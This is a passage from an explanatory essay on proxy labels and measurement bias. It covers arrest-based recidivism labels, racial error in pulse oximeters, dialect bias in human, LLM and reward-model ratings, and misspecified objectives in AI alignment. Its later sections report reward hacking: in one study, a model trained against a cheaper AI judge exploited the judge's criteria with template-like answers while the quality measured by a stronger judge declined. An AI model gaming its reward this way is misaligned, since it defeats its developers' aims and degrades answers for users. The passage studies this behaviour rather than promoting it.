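The COMPAS risk score uses a kind of arrest as its label. According to ProPublica, the news organisation whose 2016 investigation began the dispute over the score, the makers of COMPAS defined recidivism as an arrest for which police take fingerprints, with a charge and a court filing. This definition leaves out crimes that never lead to an arrest and can include arrests of innocent people.

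Researchers often treat arrests for violent crime as a fairer measure of offending than other arrests, partly because police have less discretion over whether to make them. In *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this by comparing arrests with reports of crimes, using about 3.5 million violent incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one victim and one offender, both recorded as Black or White. The reports give the offender's race even when police arrest nobody.

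Police made an arrest in 56% of incidents with a White offender and 42% of those with a Black offender. The gap was large for robbery (36% against 19%) and aggravated assault (62% against 44%), and small for murder (73% against 67%) and rape (27% against 25%).

Much of the difference came from where the crimes happened. Police made an arrest in 26% of simple assaults in Memphis, where 89% of the offenders were Black, and in 54% in Nashville, where 57% were Black. Within each city, the arrest rates for Black and White offenders were similar. But Memphis had 51% of Tennessee's incidents with Black offenders and 5% of those with White offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders.

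Fogliato and colleagues also adjusted for details of each incident, such as the use of a weapon. The remaining gap was small for assault, and for some crimes its direction depended on the victim's race, so no single correction for race would fix the label. They suggest that police may put less effort into crimes with Black victims, or that distrust may make witnesses in some communities less willing to cooperate, but their data cannot establish either explanation.

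A model trained on Tennessee's arrests would probably underestimate the risk of violence among people in Memphis, and would therefore underestimate it more for Black defendants than for White ones. For drug offences, the error may be in the opposite direction. Police find many of these crimes by looking for them, and Fogliato and colleagues cite ample evidence that racial minorities are more likely to be arrested for the offences that such policing targets. Drug sales also seldom have a victim who reports them, so researchers have no similar list of incidents to compare with the arrests. COMPAS's definition of recidivism covers both kinds of crime, so the overall direction of its error is unclear.

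The findings also complicate Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' example, in which heavy policing makes an arrest more likely for any given offence. Police agencies where a larger share of offenders were Black tended to have more officers per resident but made arrests in a smaller share of violent incidents.

The incident reports are themselves a proxy. Victims can give mistaken descriptions, and only about two in five violent victimisations in 2019 were reported to the police. The data do not identify individual offenders, so nobody can use them to see who reoffended or to correct a person's risk score. The reports are good evidence that arrest is an uneven measure of the violent crimes that police know about, at least in those 16 states.

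### Pulse oximeters

A pulse oximeter estimates the oxygen in a person's blood by shining light through the skin, usually at a fingertip. Skin pigment absorbs some of the light, which can distort the reading. A hospital might use that reading in a model that predicts which patients will deteriorate. Doctors can check the reading by testing blood from an artery, which is a much more direct check than they have for a measure of medical need.

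*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared pulse oximeter readings with arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of them. At a Michigan hospital, when the oximeter showed an apparently acceptable oxygen level of 92% to 96%, the arterial level was below 88% in 11.7% of samples from Black patients and 3.6% of those from White patients. In data from 178 other hospitals, the figures were 17.0% and 6.2%.

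This is unusually direct evidence of differential measurement, because the arterial measurement is so close to the construct. But doctors mostly take arterial samples from very ill patients, so the rates may differ in healthier people. Recorded race is also only a rough guide to skin colour.

A model that relies on the blood oxygen reading may underestimate how ill some Black patients are. If the model is trained on an accurate label, such as death within a week, it could learn to correct for the error in the reading by using information about skin colour. The size of the error in its predictions would depend on how much weight it gave the reading and what other features it had.

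The correction fails if the oximeter also supplies the label. This can happen with sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep, because sleep studies often use oxygen readings to grade its severity. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, an American hospital group, compared these readings with airflow measurements. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports that scoring based on oxygen picked up about 20% fewer of the breathing events in Black participants than in White ones. A model trained on the resulting severity grades would learn the undercount too. The comparison is less conclusive than one with arterial blood, because a pause in breathing may lower one person's oxygen less than another's even when the sensor is accurate.

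The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, first warned about the accuracy of oximeters in 2021, according to the trade publication MedTech Dive. In January 2025 the FDA issued draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes*, on how manufacturers should test new devices, citing concerns about skin pigmentation. It expects that some oximeters already on sale could meet the new criteria without major changes.

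The recommendations are not binding, and the guidance was still a draft in late 2026. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed guidance on pulse oximeters only as "under construction". Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is now a second-tier priority for fiscal 2027, meaning the agency will publish it if resources permit. The final version would replace FDA guidance from 2013.

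## Experiments with human ratings, and the link to misspecified objectives in AI alignment

Doctors can check a pulse oximeter against arterial blood. The labels that shape chatbots usually come from people's judgements, and there is no equivalent of an arterial sample for helpfulness. Developers typically show a rater a prompt and two candidate answers and ask which is better. From many such choices they train a reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and produces a score. The usual assumption is that a rater shown the prompt $x$ prefers answer $y_1$ to answer $y_2$ with probability

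$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))}},$$

where $r$ is the score. Training raises the scores of chosen answers relative to rejected ones. The developers then train the chatbot itself to give answers that score well.

Developers want helpful answers, but they record which answer a rater picked. The score then stands in for the rater's pick, even for answers that no rater has seen. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) describe the score as a proxy for a construct such as safety or helpfulness, and note that outsiders seldom know who did the rating. A single choice also has to reflect everything the rater cares about. A rater who finds one answer more accurate and the other kinder must weigh accuracy against kindness, and the data don't record how.

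### A rating as a measurement

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, treat each label as a measurement with error, much like a reading of someone's height. If rater $i$ labels item $j$ on occasion $t$, then

$$Y_{ijt} = \mu_j + \beta_j + \rho_i + \sigma_{ijt}.$$

Here $\mu_j$ is the true label and $\beta_j$ is error due to the item, which may be hard for everyone. For example, "There is a bird in a cage that can talk" could mean that either the bird or the cage can talk. $\rho_i$ covers the rater's stable tendencies, such as strictness or a lack of expertise, and $\sigma_{ijt}$ covers passing circumstances such as tiredness. For categorical labels, the sum determines the probability of a correct label.

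Some tasks may have no single true label. For example, two people can have different standards for what is offensive and each apply their own consistently. For such tasks, Chew and colleagues replace $\mu_j$ with $\mu_j + \delta_{ij}$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is the rater's own stable interpretation of the item.

A test of the framework used 500 pairs of sentences. Four raters had decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and had explained their decisions. Two months later the same raters reviewed all the labels and explanations without knowing whose they were.

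When Chew and colleagues counted any departure from the consensus as an error, error rates varied more between items than between raters, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on a log-odds scale. When they counted only labels that raters later rejected as their own mistakes, the standard deviations were 0.05 for items and 1.19 for raters. They conclude that disagreement on this task came mainly from stable differences between people, so more data would not remove it.

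The numbers better support the weaker conclusion that both sources matter. In a third analysis, of whether one rater accepted another's label, the standard deviation was 1.08 for the person judging and 0.97 for the item. Four raters are also too few to show how much raters differ in general, and judging whether one sentence follows from another differs from judging toxicity or helpfulness.

The main difficulty in detecting measurement bias is that the raters' consensus is used as the true label. If every rater marks down posts in a certain dialect, the consensus falls too, and none of the drop counts as error. To detect this bias, researchers need to change a text's dialect while keeping its meaning fixed.

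### Toxicity labels and dialect

In an early study, *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) examined two widely used collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled for toxic language. They compared the labels with the tweets' use of African American English, a dialect with its own grammar that is common among Black Americans. The more a tweet's vocabulary resembled the dialect, the more likely it was to be labelled "offensive" in one collection (a correlation of 0.42) or "abusive" in the other (0.35). Among tweets that the crowdworkers had not labelled offensive, a classifier trained on the first collection flagged 46.3% of those in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in White-aligned English.

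These figures could reflect biased ratings, real differences in what the tweets said, or both, so Sap and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,351 tweets. One group of workers saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. Workers judged that a tweet in African American English could offend someone in 42.5% of ratings when they saw only the tweet, 33.1% when they also saw the dialect, and 30.1% when they were told to consider race.

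The wording was identical, so the difference came from what the workers knew or what they thought the researchers wanted. Sap and colleagues acknowledge that a wish not to seem prejudiced may have influenced the answers. The experiment shows that a rating depends on more than the text, but not which rating is correct.

Ratings also depend on who gives them. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a later experiment in which people who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic. In Chew and colleagues' terms, a rater's tendency can depend on whose language they are judging. The amount of differential measurement in a dataset then depends partly on which raters the developer hired.

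Developers and researchers increasingly use language models as raters. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) wrote 35 short texts in two versions with the same content, one in standard American English and one in African American English. He asked 19 language models yes-or-no questions about them. The table gives the average difference in the share of "yes" answers.

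| Question | African American English minus standard English, in percentage points | Models with a gap in this direction |
|---|---|---|
| Is the tone professional? | −77 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the speaker educated? | −69 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the person hireable? | −31 | 19 of 19 |
| Does the text express anger? | +15 | 19 of 19 |
| Is the text toxic? | +9 | 18 of 19 |

The largest gaps are the most open to dispute, because some people would say that a professional tone partly means standard English. That argument doesn't apply to toxicity, where the gap is much smaller. In a separate experiment, Törnberg changed only the names in a text, and all 19 models rated people with Black-associated names as slightly more hireable than those with White-associated names. An audit that only swapped names would therefore have missed the penalty for dialect.

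### Reward models and dialect

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer. They used rule-based software to translate the prompts and answers into African American English and assumed that the better answer stayed better. All 17 models ranked the better answer first less often after translation. The drop averaged 4 percentage points and was statistically significant for 12 models. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, a model scored a refusal higher in standard English but scored the answer "1234" higher in the dialect.

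The models also gave higher scores to the standard English version of an answer than to its translation into African American English. Awkward translation could explain this, since speakers of the dialect had rated one translation tool's output 3.01 out of 5 for naturalness. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models preferred standard English, nine preferred African American English and two showed no clear preference. But those pairs were mostly tweets with no prompt, which reward models don't normally score. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) cites evidence that synthetic dialect understates the effect of real dialect, so the results from translated text could understate the effect as well as overstate it.

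When a prompt was in African American English, all 17 models preferred a reply in standard English. This finding is harder to classify as bias, because whether the preference is an error depends on what speakers of the dialect want. Mire and colleagues object to the preference, but they also cite a study in which speakers rated a chatbot that used the dialect as less trustworthy than one that used standard English.

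Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, found a less consistent pattern with reasoning problems. She gave ten reward models each problem in standard English and in African American English, with the same correct answer. Eight models scored the two versions differently, but the direction depended on the task. Algorithm problems scored higher in standard English, while logic and planning problems scored slightly higher in African American English. All the effects were small.

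A gap like this may not affect training. The formula for preferences uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so an amount added to both cancels out. Yang compared one answer across two versions of a prompt, so the gap could be harmless in this way. Mire and colleagues' 4-point drop is more worrying because it concerns which of two answers to the same prompt gets the higher score.

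### Deciding what to measure

Several of these disputes are about the construct, not the data. Wallach and colleagues argue that evaluating generative AI is a social science measurement problem, and that developers tend to skip the step where such disputes should happen. They distinguish four levels. A background concept includes everything people might mean by a term. A systematized concept is one explicit definition tied to things people can observe. The instruments are the guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules that apply the definition, and the measurements are the results.

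The main example is text that demeans social groups. A developer would choose the groups, list demeaning linguistic patterns, such as comparing people to animals or diseases, and only then write instructions for raters. Members of the groups could object to the list before anyone used it, perhaps because it left out calling disabled people "inspirational". Such objections are much harder to make when the definition exists only inside a classifier.

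Wallach and colleagues criticise two popular tests of stereotyping, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, for building an instrument directly from a loose definition. Crowdworkers had to decide for themselves whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype. In Chew and colleagues' framework, the resulting disagreement would look like a difference between raters, although the designers could have prevented much of it.

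The argument is supported by examples like these, not by a comparison of evaluations that did and didn't follow the advice. It also doesn't settle which definition to use. In *Toward Valid Measurement of (Un)fairness for Generative AI*, Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025) propose that anyone measuring unfairness should specify the harm or benefit, the factors that should make no difference to it, and the factors that justify a difference. For Törnberg's question about hireability, an employer would have to decide whether dialect is ever relevant to the job.

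### Objectives that leave something out

So far the ratings have served as labels for the reward model to predict. Once developers train a chatbot to score well on the reward model, that model also becomes an objective. AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people want, has long studied proxy misspecification, in which a system's objective differs from what its designers want, often by omitting part of what they want.

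Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a general result about incomplete objectives. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so past a certain point the robot can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The objective gives no weight to the omitted attributes, so a robot maximizing it will sacrifice them for any gain in the others, however small.

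Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimizing any fixed objective of this kind eventually makes the person worse off, by an arbitrarily large amount, if two conditions hold. Pushing the world too far in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable, and at least one attribute omitted from the objective must be able to fall far enough. They illustrate this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. If the objective includes only two of these, such as revenue and engagement, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two are chosen.

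They also show two ways to avoid the loss. The robot could leave the omitted attributes unchanged, although this is difficult when nobody has listed them. Alternatively, the person could keep revising the objective, which works if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, observed a similar rise and fall when they trained a language model to answer medical questions. A weaker, cheaper AI judge checked each answer against a list of criteria, and the reward was the share it marked as satisfied. Every 20 steps, this judge and a stronger one both graded the model's answers to a separate set of 1,000 prompts. Both scores rose at first, but the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's climbed to 72%. In a similar run on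 science questions, the stronger judge's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%.

A judge that was always too strict would have lowered the whole curve without making it turn down. The stronger judge could still have become less accurate as the answers changed, but the answers also became more repetitive and template-like, which suggests that the model was exploiting the criteria. Yang and colleagues reduced the decline by ignoring a random subset of the criteria at each step. When they dropped about half, the score on science questions fell 16.4 points from its peak instead of 21.5.

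The reward in these runs did not come from human ratings. Gao and colleagues found the same shape in 2023 with trained reward models, but *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that a fixed model took the place of human raters there too. Not every imperfect reward leads to a decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is wrong by the same amount for every answer ranks answers exactly as the true reward would, and *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some errors that do change the ranking are harmless or even helpful in training.

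### How the two problems differ and combine

Measurement bias and proxy misspecification both involve treating a proxy as the construct, and accuracy on the proxy hides both problems. The health-cost algorithm predicted costs well, and the medical model's scores from the judge used to train it kept rising.

But the health-cost algorithm caused harm just by predicting costs accurately, without anyone training a system to raise or lower them. The harm also depended on a difference between groups. If costs had understated everyone's illness equally, the algorithm would have ranked patients correctly. A misspecified objective can do harm without any difference between groups. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model includes only one person, and a medical chatbot that fills its answers with templates is worse for everyone who uses it. The damage from misspecification also typically grows as optimization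 gets stronger, whereas a cost prediction can be unfair the first time a hospital uses it.

The two can combine when a reward model measures one group's preferences less well. Suppose an answer has technical detail, $d$, and plain wording, $p$, and limited space means $d^2 + p^2 = 100$. An answer is worth $d$ to people in group A, who care only about detail, and $d + p$ to people in group B, who want both. If all the raters come from A, the reward model learns to score answers by $d$ alone.

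| Point in training | Detail | Plain wording | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.8 | 9.6 | 2.8 | 12.4 |
| Early | 6.0 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| Late | 9.6 | 2.8 | 9.6 | 12.4 |
| End | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

Group A gains throughout, while B gains at first but ends up worse off than at the start. The reward model would still predict held-out ratings perfectly, because those ratings also come from A. If nine in ten users are in A, average value rises from 3.8 to 10, so a satisfaction survey would not reveal the problem either. Stopping early would leave B better off and A worse off, so how long to train is partly a question of fairness.

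Separate experiments show that reward models rank answers less accurately in translated African American English, and that training against an imperfect reward can make answers worse. The connection between these findings is an inference. Neither Mire and colleagues nor *The Dialect Tax* trained a chatbot on the scores they examined, and the medical and science runs did not compare groups of users. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem could apply to group B alone, but nobody knows whether a real chatbot meets its conditions. The comparison with the health-cost algorithm is an analogy, based on the fact that both cases confuse a proxy with a construct. A direct test would train a chatbot on one group's ratings and have both groups grade its answers at several points in training.
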